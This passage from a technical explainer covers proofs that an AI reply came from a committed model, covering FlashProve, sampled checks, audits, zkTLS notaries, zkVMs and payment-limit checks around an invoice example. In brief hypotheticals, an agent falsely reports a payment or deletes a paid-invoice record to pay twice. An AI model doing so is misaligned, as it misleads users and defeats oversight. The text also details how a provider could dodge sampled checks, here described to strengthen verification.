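The prover merges proofs in pairs, so eight become four, then two, then one. It merges the results for different operations and layers in the same way, and the final proof is the same size however large the model is. This recursion is practical because the system alternates between two elliptic curves, mathematical structures common in cryptography, which are matched so that proofs made with either one can be verified efficiently using the other. Merging makes the verifier's job easier but adds work for the prover, because every merge needs its own proof.

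Yunxiao Wang also proposes reusing the proof for a weight matrix in later multiplications, which could save a great deal of computation because the weights stay the same. But the test for a matrix product depends on a random number z, and the proof for the weight matrix contains sums computed with z. If the provider knows z in advance, it can look for a wrong result that passes. With z = 2, the correct row (3, 4) gives 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, and so does the false row (1, 5). The provider therefore has to commit to its result before it learns z, even when it reuses a proof.

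### How FlashProve works

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, among others. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect when a routing service substitutes a model or an attacker tampers with the model's output. The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. An earlier open-source system, VerInf, also produced a proof for this model but took over 14 hours for 1,000 tokens.

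#### Committing once and proving each request

The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them, once per model, and users download the commitment once. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The limit probably exists because every proof opens a few randomly chosen pieces of the encoded weights. The encoding contains only enough added randomness to hide the weights for a limited number of openings.

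For each request, the provider records the run's matrix products, roundings and other operations. It then proves that these operations follow the model's rules and use the committed weights. The proof hides the weights, the intermediate values and which experts were selected, but not the model's architecture.

#### A construction based on hashes

FlashProve is built from an interactive oracle proof, a protocol in which the prover writes long tables of numbers and the verifier reads only a few random entries. The prover encodes the tables as polynomials, so those few entries are very likely to reveal any change. FlashProve then uses Merkle trees and the Fiat–Shamir method to turn the protocol into a file.

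*Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that a single FlashProve run involves about 2,000 sumchecks and that the system uses the BLAKE2 hash function. FlashProve doesn't use elliptic curves, unlike NanoZK and ZK-DeepSeek, whose soundness depends on a mathematical problem that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. No similarly effective quantum attack on hash functions is known, so Anthropic expects FlashProve's proofs to remain secure against quantum computers.

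#### Proving only the experts that ran

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Its expert layers replace the single feed-forward step with 128 alternative versions, called experts, and one shared expert that processes every token. A small router, unrelated to the routers that relay commands, scores the 128 experts and sends each token to one of them, so each token uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights.

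FlashProve's record contains only the experts that ran, so the prover's work grows with the 17 billion active weights rather than all 400 billion. The proof also has to show that the router selected the right expert. Otherwise, a provider could save memory by sending every token to the same expert while still using only committed weights. The selection stays secret because it depends on hidden values inside the model.

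Different tokens usually select different experts, so a long text may still need most of the model's weights. FlashProve keeps the weights in main memory and loads them onto the graphics chip in layer-sized segments, so a single chip can handle a model too large for its own memory (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

#### Proving in batches after the reply

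The provider sends the reply first and generates the proof later on separate hardware. The full text is known by then, so the prover can process all the reply's tokens together, much as a model reads a prompt. The prover can also batch up to 64 requests. Requests in a batch share the random queries that check the weight commitment, which avoids repeated work, but each client still receives a separate proof.

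Because of this delay, a proof can't stop a tampered reply from reaching the user. An agent that receives an altered payment instruction would have to wait for the proof before contacting the bank. If it pays immediately, the proof can only reveal the fraud afterwards.

### What a FlashProve proof covers

News reports differ on how much of a reply FlashProve's proofs cover. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, writes that each reply comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a more detailed account of Anthropic's technical report, reports that each proof in the main test checked only the first output token after the prompt. The researchers also ran a test in which the proofs checked every token of the reply. FlashProve can therefore cover a whole reply, although the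 proofs behind its best-known results covered only the first token.

The figure of 110 tokens per second, which most reports quote, comes from the main test. It counts all 1,024 tokens in each request, although the proof checked the model's choice of only one. In a second test, checking every reply token took no measurable extra time. This is plausible because the first output token depends on the whole prompt, so even a proof of that one token must cover almost the entire pass. A proof of the full reply mainly adds the vocabulary scores and comparisons at more positions. Judging by the reported speeds, about 36% of the tokens in the second test belonged to replies.

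The two settings give a user very different guarantees. If the reply is "Payment sent to Acme" and the proof checks only the first token, it establishes only that the committed model would have started with "Payment". A cheaper model could have written the rest. Checking one token is enough when the model has to answer "yes" or "no", but an agent's tool call needs a check on every token, including the account number. The user's software therefore has to check which positions a proof covers. It also has to require that the last covered position holds the end token, because otherwise the reply could have been cut short.

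The check that 孙 describes confirms that the selected token had the highest score, so it works only for greedy decoding. Most chat services draw tokens at random, and an honest reply would fail the check as soon as one draw produced a token other than the highest-scoring one. A provider could switch to greedy decoding for requests that need a proof. That may be acceptable for payments, where variety has no value, but it would change the character of other replies. Alternatively, the provider could add a proof of the random draw.

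FlashProve supports at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt. The invoice 4417 example would fit if the app sent only the command and a few results, but an agent's instructions and list of tools can reach the limit on their own. The limit also rules out most long documents and long hidden reasoning.

The verifier needs the commitment, the input, the output and the proof. A provider that adds a hidden prompt would therefore have to show the prompt to the user or extend the system so that the proof treats it as part of the witness. FlashProve's commitment covers only the weights, so users would need another way to confirm the prompt and other settings that Song's commitment includes.

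Finally, the proof applies to an integer version of the model, which the researchers made from public 4-bit weights. To guarantee a proof for every reply, a provider would have to serve that version as well. Anthropic itself calls the work "intermediate progress".

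## Checking a random part of the computation

FlashProve and other full proof systems prove every operation behind the tokens they cover. A sampled proof covers only randomly chosen parts of the computation, so it takes less work. Sampling is useful because most ways of saving money on a reply make a large part of the computation wrong. If a provider swaps in a smaller model, for example, nearly every intermediate value is wrong, and a few hundred random checks would reveal it.

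### Committing before learning what to prove

If the provider knows in advance which parts it will have to prove, it can compute those correctly and skip the rest. Any fixed choice of layers allows this, even one that includes the most important layers. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes checking only some of a model's layers, therefore includes a version that picks layers at random after the provider has published its commitment.

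Song's FlashProve-Next uses the same order:

1. The provider runs the model and records the inputs and outputs of every block. A block is a small piece of the run, such as one matrix product for one token.
2. It commits to all these values with a Merkle tree.
3. A random challenge that depends on the commitment selects k blocks.
4. The provider proves that each selected block follows from its recorded inputs and the committed weights.

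The output of one block and the input of the next are the same entry in the tree, so the provider can't record one value as the output and a different value as the input. However, the commitment doesn't show that any value is correct. If the challenge doesn't select a block, that block's recorded output may be unrelated to its input.

### The chance of catching a bad run

Suppose a share s of the blocks is wrong. One random check misses the bad blocks with probability 1 − s, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance of catching the provider is therefore

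1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 blocks, of which 100 are bad. Ten checks catch the provider about 65% of the time. If half the blocks were bad, ten checks would catch it 99.9% of the time, but if only one were bad, they would catch it 1% of the time.

Blocks differ greatly in size, so Song's system selects each block with probability proportional to the computation it requires, and s is the share of the total computation that is wrong. A table in the model commitment lists how much computation each block requires. Otherwise, a provider could claim that its bad blocks require almost none, and the challenge would rarely select them.

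### Allowing for repeated attempts

Because a hash function generates the challenge, a dishonest provider can retry in private, changing a random value in its commitment until the challenge selects only correctly computed blocks.

Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts over the lifetime of the service. If half the cost is bad, 105 checks miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt, so the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most

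2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

or about one in two trillion. Song's overall target is 2⁻⁴⁰, and half of that is reserved for other ways the proof could fail, so 104 checks would not be enough.

Smaller bad shares need more checks. FlashProve-Next draws from three separate pools, so the total is three times the number for one pool:

| Threshold | Checks per pool | Total checks | Estimated proving cost relative to the default |
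|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The guarantee applies only when at least the threshold share of the computation is wrong. At the default setting, it doesn't rule out a provider getting just under half the computation wrong in every reply. The 105 checks would still almost certainly catch this, because they would miss a 49% share only once in about 2¹⁰² attempts. But they would miss a 10% share about once in 64,000 attempts, and a computer can try that many hashes quickly.

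An outside challenge removes most of this advantage. The user or an auditor records the provider's commitment before releasing the random seed that determines the selection. In this mode, Song uses 51 checks per pool, or 153 in total, which limits a cheating provider's total chance of success over 2³⁰ attempts to at most 2⁻²⁰. Whoever releases the seed must accept only one commitment per request, or the provider could prepare several and use one that avoids the checks.

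### Why prompt and reply need separate checks

For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, generating the reply takes only about 5% of the computation by Song's accounting. A provider could process the prompt with the right model and write the whole reply with one that needs less computation. If the checks were drawn from a single pool covering both prompt and reply, the incorrect share would be about 0.05, far below the threshold. In roughly one attempt in 200, all 105 checks would miss the reply.

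Generation is also where a provider can save the most money, so Song puts the computation at positions where the model generates a token in one pool and the computation for the rest of the input in another. In the example, everything in the generation pool would be wrong, so any check there would expose the cheaper model. A third pool covers the decoding rule. Each check in it tests whether one generated token follows from the model's scores and the committed random draw.

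### How much of a run common cheats spoil

Song measured the bad share for several kinds of cheating with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights. Each test used six prompts and 48 generated tokens per prompt:

| Cheat | Bad share, counting each block alone | Bad share, counting earlier blocks too |
|---|---|---|
| Using the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B | 82% | 100% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits | 68% | 100% |
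| Skipping every second layer | 23% | 97% |
| Skipping every second layer and recording zeros | 0.01% | 99% |
| Letting attention use only 16 tokens | 8% | 100% |

The case with zeros shows a flaw in checking blocks separately. Any matrix multiplied by a vector of zeros gives zeros, so a provider can skip a layer, record zeros as the layer's inputs and outputs, and pass every check on its matrix products. To fix this, Song counts a block as bad if anything it depends on, up to three steps back, is bad. Elsewhere in the paper, Song puts the corrected share for this cheat at 38%, which would be below the default threshold.

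A provider could still evade a check that looks three steps back by replacing all the prompt's vectors with zeros above an early layer, because everything further up would then look consistent. Song estimates that in a model with 80 layers, doing this after layer 6 would skip 92% of the work on the prompt while the share counted as bad stayed near 4%. Nobody has measured how much this would damage the replies. Song classes it as an exotic attack and excludes it from the guarantee because checking every dependency would make proofs require far more computation.

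### Measured proofs

Song produced proofs of complete replies from two small models:

| Model and checks | Graphics card | Total proving time | Proof size | Time to check on a processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 315 checks | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER, 16 GB | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 153 checks with an outside seed | RTX 6000D, 84 GB | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, 6 checks | RTX 6000D, 84 GB | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

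The proof with 315 checks covered 152 tokens, including 11 in a hidden prompt and 116 in hidden reasoning. The model took 3.84 seconds to run, and proving took about 1,000 times as long. In the run with 153 checks, proving took about 100 times as long as running the model. That run used newer software, a larger graphics card and fewer checks, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed. The proof with 315 checks also went back only one step instead of three.

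The Qwen3-4B result shows that the software can handle a model with four billion weights, but six checks offer little security. With two checks per pool, a pool that was half wrong would pass a quarter of the time.

In a separate test with 12 checks on Qwen3-0.6B, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, which included cases of altered weights, weights rounded to 4 bits, skipped layers, a shortened context and a changed hidden prompt. Thirteen cases are too few to confirm probabilities such as 2⁻⁴⁰, which are derived mathematically.

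Song has only estimates for longer texts. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B would contain about 3.4 billion committed numbers at 4,096 tokens and 5 to 7 billion at 32,768. In tests on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, some matrix products were proved with publicly revealed weights, but they were not connected to a reply.

### An earlier design that reached 70 billion weights

Lim and Yong (2026) apply sampling to a much larger model in *Seal, Then Sample*. They divide a run into chunks, most of them half a layer, and commit to the values at every boundary. The provider always proves the chunks that contain the prompt and the answer, plus a few chosen at random.

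For Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, they proved five of 163 chunks: the first, the last and three chosen at random from the 161 in between. This took 1,259 seconds and produced a 4.34 MiB proof, which the verifier checked in 46 seconds. Running the integer version of the model beforehand took about 13.5 hours on an ordinary processor.

Checking three of the 161 chunks at random is much better at detecting a swapped model than an isolated false value. If exactly one chunk is wrong, the chance of selecting it is 3/161, or 1.9%. If half are wrong, the chance of selecting at least one of them is about 87%. If the provider used a completely different model, practically any selection would reveal the swap.

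Lim and Yong compared different sample sizes for the same run of the smaller TinyLlama model. Proving seven of the 47 chunks took 277 seconds, while proving all of them took 1,256 seconds. The smaller proof had only an 11% chance of detecting a single bad chunk, so most of the time saved came from accepting a higher risk of missing one.

Lim and Yong's experiments show how easily a provider can retry until the random checks miss the wrong chunks. In their GPT-2 test, a false value made two of 25 chunks wrong, and each new attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With three random checks, the provider needed 1.35 attempts on average. Lim and Yong therefore require the challenge that selects the chunks to come from outside the provider, although their timing runs didn't use an outside challenge. Their prototype doesn't hide the model's weights. FlashProve-Next adds zero knowledge to hide them and runs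 enough checks to account for retries.

### A changed amount in a payment

Suppose the model correctly generates a payment of 250 euros for invoice 4417, and a dishonest employee of the provider changes the amount to 2,500. This may alter only one or two output tokens. The model can then continue normally from the altered text, so every other token and all the computation in the layers are correct.

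If one of the reply's 500 generated tokens, including hidden reasoning, is wrong, the bad share is 0.2%. The 105 checks on generated tokens would find it about 19% of the time. About four out of five attempts would pass, so the employee could soon obtain a valid proof by retrying. With an outside seed and only one attempt, the 51 checks would find the wrong token about 10% of the time. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

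Adding more random checks is impractical. Finding one wrong token in 500 with the same certainty as in the default setting would take about 36,000 random draws, which is more work than checking all 500 tokens once. The proof would also have to cover every layer, because the employee could instead falsify a few internal values so that the model's scores favour the wrong amount.

Only someone who controls the prover can exploit this gap. If a router changes the amount in the command or the reply, the proof fails, as a full proof would.

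FlashProve-Next does check one property of every token. If the request prescribes an exact format for the reply, the proof shows that the format allows each token. The format can contain fixed values, so an app that already knows the amount could allow only 250 in the amount field. The provider then could not prove a reply with 2,500, whichever tokens the challenge selected.

### Auditing whole requests

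Sampling can also apply to requests, with the provider committing to every run but proving only the few that someone selects after the reply. If a proof takes 100 times the model's own computing time, proving 1% of replies would still roughly double the total work. With Song's prototype, the audit rate currently has to be 1% or less to avoid more than roughly doubling the work.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor that sends requests that look like those of ordinary users. The auditor reveals its identity and demands evidence only after receiving a reply. The provider can't prepare for this because it committed to the model's token scores when it replied. Recording and committing to this data reduced the service's speed by at most 1%. The tests used a protected area of a processor to provide the evidence, instead of a zero-knowledge proof.

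Repeated audits can catch a dishonest provider even if they recognise only a small share of dishonest replies. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit recognises 1% of the dishonest replies, each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider. About 3,000 audits then catch it with 95% probability, however many requests it handles. In the tests, the audit recognised at least 42% of replies from a substituted model and between 1.3% and 10.3% of those from a model with 8-bit weights.

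These figures depend on Guo and colleagues' assumption that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. If it altered one request in a million, 3,000 audited requests would have only a 0.3% chance of including an altered one.

### When audits deter cheating

Let g be the provider's gain from cheating on one request, a the probability of an audit, p the probability that an audit detects the cheating, and F the penalty. The average profit from cheating is g − apF, so it doesn't pay if

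apF > g.

Lim and Yong state the same condition. If audits always detect cheating, the audit rate times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. For example, if a cheaper model saves one cent per request and the audit rate is 1%, the penalty must be more than one euro per dishonest request. Weaker audits require much larger penalties: at the 1.9% detection rate from the 70-billion-weight test, the penalty would have to be about 54 times the gain even if someone audited every request. The provider must also pay if it refuses to supply a proof, because otherwise it could refuse whenever an audit would expose it.

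*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) derives a similar rule for networks in which a second server sometimes repeats a request to check the first. An honest server earns a reward R and pays a computing cost C. A dishonest one skips the computation, earns R if nobody checks, and loses a deposit S if somebody does. If the servers don't collude, honesty pays better when the probability of a check is greater than C/(R + S). With a reward of 2 cents, a cost of 1 cent and a deposit of 98 cents, checking just over 1% of requests is enough.

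Their rule assumes that a cheating server gains no more than its normal reward. This fits a server that cheats to save computation, but not one that diverts a payment. Changing a payment from 250 euros to 2,500 could bring a thief 2,250 euros. At an audit rate of 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 225,000 euros, and the person responsible would have to pay it. It would not deter a hacker who controls the provider's computers for a day, because the hacker has no deposit to lose.

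Relying on the risk of discovery to deter cheating predates language models. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell define a protocol's "deterrence factor" as the minimum probability that it detects an attempt to cheat. They have in mind companies and institutions that would cheat if they could do so without damaging their reputations. They stress that their guarantee doesn't rule out successful cheating.

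Random audits therefore can't reliably protect a user making a single irreversible payment. At an audit rate of 1%, an altered payment has a 99% chance of escaping examination. Even if it is audited, the audit begins after the reply, when the bank may already have sent the money. The penalty may discourage the next theft, but it doesn't return the 2,250 euros unless the provider also has to compensate the user. To prevent the loss, the app would have to request a full proof of this tool call and hold the payment until the proof had passed.

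## Proving tool calls and checking actions against the command

Even a full proof of the payment call for invoice 4417 would not show that the delivery system sent "received" or that the bank got the order. Evidence for both has to come from the agent's connections to those two services.

Users don't need such evidence if the agent's software runs on a device they trust, because the software gets the answer directly from the delivery system. But many agents run on a company's servers. Providers also run some tools themselves, and Wang and colleagues point out that users can't observe these tools even when the rest of the agent runs on their own device. In both cases, the user has only the host's report of what a tool returned. A bank that wants to confirm the delivery before it pays is in the same position.

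### Why a saved web session proves nothing

Online services protect their connections with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. When a connection opens, the server proves its identity by presenting a certificate and signing part of the opening exchange, called the handshake. The two sides then derive the same secret keys. Every later message includes an authentication tag, a short value computed from the encrypted message and a shared key. The tag lets the receiver detect any change made in transit.

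The tag proves that a record is genuine only to the two ends of the connection, because both hold the key. If the delivery system returns "not received", the agent's host can write "received" instead, encrypt it with the same key and compute a valid tag. Nobody else can tell the result from a genuine record, since the server signed the handshake but not the response. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares the record of a session that one party ran alone to a screenshot, which its owner could have edited.

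zkTLS adds a witness to the session. The witness has to take part while the connection is open, because afterwards the host could already have written any record it liked, and no later proof can rule that out.

### Splitting the key with a witness

TLSNotary, an open-source project from a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation, offers two ways to include a witness. The default uses multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. For the delivery query, it works as follows:

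1. The host connects to the delivery server, which sees an ordinary TLS connection.
2. The host and the witness perform the handshake together. As TLSNotary's *Handshake* explains, each ends up with a share of the session key and neither learns the whole key.
3. They encrypt the request and process the answer together. The host can read the answer, while the witness has only commitments to what the two sides sent.
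4. The host reveals the parts of the answer it wants to show and proves in zero knowledge that they match the commitments.

The witness and the host each hold a share of the key, which has a 1 wherever the shares differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, if a four-bit key is 1011 and the witness holds 0110, the host holds 1101. Each share alone is a random string that reveals nothing about the key, so the host can't compute a valid tag for a false answer without the witness's help.

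If the user's own device acts as the witness, the user doesn't have to trust the host or any third party. But an auditor who examines the payment next week can't take part in today's session, and a bank may not want to join every delivery query. In such cases, a third party called a notary acts as the witness and signs a statement about the session. Anyone can check the signature later, but they have to trust the notary, because a notary and a host that collude can combine their shares and fabricate the whole session.

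Requiring statements from several independent notaries makes collusion harder, but each notary needs its own session, so the host must repeat the request. Querying the delivery status three times is safe, while sending the payment three times could cost the user 750 euros. For payments, the host would have to send the payment order once and then query its status in a separate session with each notary.

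The notary doesn't see the text of the session, and the host can hide most of it from everyone else too. For the invoice, the host could reveal the number 4417 and the status while hiding the prices, the other orders and its password. It can also prove a property of hidden data. IPTF, an Ethereum group that documents privacy methods for institutions, gives the example of an investor who proves that a brokerage account holds more than a required minimum without showing the balance.

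A host that can hide text could mislead the verifier by revealing only "received" when the server's answer was "not received". The verifier must therefore insist on seeing the complete status field and proof that it belongs to invoice 4417. To check both, it needs a program that reads the server's format. IPTF warns that such programs stop working when the website or service changes its format.

### Watching the connection from a proxy

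Splitting the key is slow because the two parties exchange a lot of data before the session can begin. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a second method that avoids most of this exchange. The witness forwards the encrypted messages between the host and the server and keeps a copy. The host holds the whole key, but it can't change an answer that the witness has already recorded.

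The host could still try to give a false key that turns the recorded bytes into different text. After the session, it therefore proves three things in zero knowledge:

- It derived the session keys correctly from a secret that it agreed with the server.
- Those keys decrypt the closing messages of the handshake, and the contents match what the secret should produce.
- The same keys explain the authentication tags on every message from the server.

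This method also assumes that the witness's connection reaches the real server. If an attacker diverts it to a fake server, the witness records a session that the real server never had. The connection also comes from the witness's internet address instead of the host's. Many services block data-centre addresses to keep out automated traffic, so a bank might refuse the connection.

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares the two methods on simulated networks, with a request of 1 kilobyte and a response of 2 kilobytes:

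| Connection | Split key | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

Most of the difference comes from about 30 megabytes that the host has to upload before a split-key session. At 5 megabits per second, this takes about 52 seconds. The delay hardly matters for an invoice due on Friday, but it would greatly slow an agent that makes dozens of tool calls.

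TLSNotary's software supports only TLS 1.2, so it can't cover a server that accepts only TLS 1.3. The PSE lab's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused and a first production release as planned for the second half of 2026. The TLSNotary project has since announced a beta version.

Peer, a prominent zkTLS user that exchanges ordinary money for cryptocurrency, stopped using it to confirm payments because it was too slow, and moved the check to protected hardware in Amazon's cloud. Peer says this cut the wait from about 30 seconds to under one. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) concedes that the change makes false confirmations harder, because Peer alone held the old signing key. It objects that users' login credentials now appear as plain text inside the hardware, whereas zkTLS kept them from Peer. TLSNotary, which says it isn't neutral, proposes combining the two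 approaches by running the witness inside the protected hardware, where it would still see only encrypted data.

### Notarising the replies of a closed model

A host can also use zkTLS for its connection to the model. This suits closed models, whose providers offer no proofs, because the provider doesn't have to change anything. In VET, a framework by Grigor and colleagues, a notary witnesses the agent's calls to the model's service, and the host attaches the resulting evidence to each decision.

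They measured the delay with requests of 500 bytes and replies of 1 kilobyte. Multiples in brackets compare each time with a direct call:

| Model | Direct call | First message with notary | 32nd message with notary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s (1.5×) | 7.30 s (3.4×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s (1.4×) | 6.61 s (3.7×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s (1.2×) | 8.86 s (1.9×) |
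| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s (1.8×) | 5.94 s (7.9×) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.59 s (1.8×) | 6.03 s (6.7×) |

The added time depends on message length, not model size. It grows during a conversation because the agent resends the whole history with every request. Grigor and colleagues report a typical overhead of less than three times a direct call, but four of the five models had exceeded that by the 32nd message. To reduce the delay, they open a new notarised connection for each message and prepare the next one while the model is answering. Their own notary allowed 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, but a public one allowed only 4 kilobytes of upload, which an agent's list of tools alone could fill.

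They also built a trading agent that used two kinds of evidence. The agent fetched market prices through protected hardware that reads the traffic, since the prices are public. It used a notary for the model's decisions to keep the prompts and access keys secret. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the protected hardware also handled the model's traffic. The difference is unimportant for a few trades a day.

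A notarised reply shows only that the provider's server sent it, not which model wrote it. The agent must also connect directly to the provider. If it connects to a router, the notary can confirm only what the router sent, which may be an altered payment. Grigor and colleagues add that a host can reuse old evidence and choose which outputs to show. A nonce in each request would expose reused evidence, but the host could still ask several times and present the answer it prefers.

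### Proving tools that are ordinary programs

zkTLS covers tools that other organisations run. If a tool is a program on the host's own computer, such as a script that adds up the lines of an invoice, the host can prove that it ran the program correctly. A zkVM lets it do so without anyone designing special equations for that program:

1. The developer compiles the program into instructions for a simple imaginary processor and publishes a commitment to them.
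2. The host runs the program and records the processor's state after every instruction.
3. The host proves that each state follows from the one before, that the first contains the input, and that the last contains the output.

Suppose the processor holds 180 and 70, and the next instruction adds the second number to the first. The next state must hold 250 and 70. If the record contains 2,500 and 70 instead, it violates the equation for addition and the proof fails. If the host runs a different program, the instructions no longer match the commitment.

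This generality makes proofs slow to produce. *Binding Agent ID* presents BAID, an identity system for agents that uses a zkVM to check the operator's face against a stored template, then the agent's configuration, and then each turn of its work. On an Apple M1 computer, five such steps took 73 milliseconds to run and 162 seconds to prove, about 2,200 times as long. Checking a proof took between 14 and 93 milliseconds. Each proof contains the previous one, so proofs grew from 238 kilobytes after the first step to 1,236 after the fifth. The paper's appendix, however, gives a constant size of 150 to 250 kilobytes for any number of turns.

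BAID's proofs cover the agent's own program but not the language model, which runs on a remote service. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes BAID as proving "full inference", which would include running the model, but the design in *Binding Agent ID* doesn't support that description. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* offers its own faster proof, which takes 174 to 750 milliseconds, depending on the length of the output. This proof shows that an agent's reply resembles a second reply produced by replaying the request. It doesn't show which model produced the second reply, so the verifier has to trust the replay service.

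A zkVM has no connection to the outside world, so it can correctly process false input. In BAID's face check, anyone who has copied the stored template can submit the copy as the new photograph, and the two will match perfectly. The same problem affects the answer from the delivery system. *Binding Agent ID* proposes to check the whole TLS session inside the zkVM, including the certificate, the keys and the authentication tags. But it mentions no witness to the session, only a host that records it. That host has the full key, so it could complete a genuine handshake, encrypt a false "received" and pass all these checks. To prevent this, BAID would need one of TLSNotary's two methods or something similar.

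### Joining the tools to the model's proof

Separate proofs for the model and the tools don't yet show that they belong to the same task. A host could combine a correct run of the model with an authentic delivery record for a different invoice. To connect them, a joint proof has to establish that:

- the request in the zkTLS session is the one in the model's tool call
- the tokens inserted into the transcript are the server's answer, converted by a fixed program
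- the answer arrived before the model continued from it

Checking each item requires only comparing commitments or verifying a short conversion. For invoice 4417, the number in the model's query must equal the number in the request, and "received" in the transcript must come from the status field of the response.

zkAgent makes this connection. It ties each tool result to a zkTLS or zkVM proof and combines these with the one-pass proof of the model's transcript, so the user checks a single proof. Wang and colleagues tested it on a run of a coding assistant, which took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to check. Their summary of the result doesn't give the model's size. Their 512-token test with GPT-2 took about 205 seconds to prove, at 0.40 seconds per token. The coding run took less than half as long, so it probably involved a similarly small model and a short transcript. Coding assistants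 in everyday use work through many thousands of tokens with far larger models.

A joint proof withstands only those attackers that every component withstands, a rule that Grigor and colleagues prove in a general form. If zkAgent's evidence for the delivery comes from a notary, a dishonest notary can defeat the whole proof, even if the mathematics of the model's part is sound.

### Checking the payment instead of the model

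Before the bank pays, it may matter little which model proposed the payment, as long as the payment itself is right. The user can therefore leave the model unproved and have a small program compare each proposed payment with explicit limits. For invoice 4417, the program accepts a payment only if:

- the account number is the one the user has stored for Acme
- the amount is at most 250 euros
- no earlier payment names invoice 4417
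- authentic evidence from the delivery system gives the status of invoice 4417 as "received"

The program needs only a few comparisons and a signature check. It produces these results:

| Proposed payment, after receipt | Result |
|---|---|
| 250 euros to Acme's stored account | Accept |
| 2,500 euros to Acme's stored account | Reject |
| 250 euros to the account in a false note | Reject |
| A second payment of 250 euros to Acme | Reject |
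| 1 euro to Acme's stored account | Accept |

The check stops the thief who planted false bank details in the delivery record, which a proof of the model's run can't do. The check works equally well if a router changed the amount or the provider used a cheaper model. But it doesn't cover the agent's other output, so an agent that never pays, or that tells the user about a payment it didn't make, breaks none of the limits.

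The rule about earlier payments works only if the agent can't edit the list of paid invoices. Otherwise, the agent could delete the entry for invoice 4417 and pay it again. The program must also approve and record each payment in a single step. If it doesn't, two identical requests that arrive together could both pass before either appears on the list.

### Who writes the limits

The last row of the table shows how easily a translation can go wrong. The user asked for a payment of 250 euros, but the program allows "at most 250". A payment of 1 euro would pass the check, use up the only permitted payment for invoice 4417 and leave Acme 249 euros short. The rule should have been "exactly 250 euros", since "at most" suits a command such as "buy a train ticket for up to 250 euros".

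Mistakes with units cause larger errors. If the bank's software counts in cents, a limit of 250 euros entered as 250 allows only 2.50 euros. If a model converts euros to cents twice, the limit rises to 25,000 euros. A proof that the payment complied with the limit would still pass, because it shows only that the program applied the rule it received.

Somebody who understands the command therefore has to write or approve the limits. A person can do this for a single invoice, and a company can set standing rules for all its suppliers. More often, a model drafts the limits and the user signs them, as with the payment mandates described earlier. In a hackathon project on Devfolio, for example, an agent turns a chat message into a structured order, the user signs it, and a zero-knowledge proof ties the later transaction to the signed order. Because the user may miss an error before signing, the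 model that drafted the limits should not also explain them.

Software can correct some of a model's mistakes. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) presents a chat interface for zero-knowledge proofs of statistical analyses, in which the tools check, complete and override the values the model supplies. This works when the server has the right value, such as the identifier of a user's dataset. A payment tool could likewise replace a mistyped account number with the one stored for Acme. But it couldn't determine whether the user meant 250 or 2,500 euros without an invoice to check against.

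### Enforcing the verdict

Checking a payment against the user's command protects the money only if no payment can go through without passing the check. If the agent has the password to the bank account, it can ignore a rejection and send the order directly. The check therefore has to run at the bank, or in a separate service that holds the payment key and keeps it from the agent. That service must also send exactly the payment it checked, or the agent could change the account number after approval.

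*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) describes a payment system in which the agent never has the user's keys. The system records the user's limits as signed mandates, holds the money in escrow while the agent works, and releases it only when the evidence meets conditions set in advance. That evidence can include TLSNotary records and attestations from protected hardware.

A blockchain can verify a proof and release the payment in a single transaction. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* proposes this for x402, a standard that software uses to pay for individual web requests. The customer locks up the money, and the provider proves that an agreed program turned the customer's input into the delivered output. The transaction that verifies the proof and pays the provider also publishes the output. If no valid proof arrives by the deadline, the customer can take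 the money back. According to the paper, exchanging data for money against a zero-knowledge proof is an older idea.

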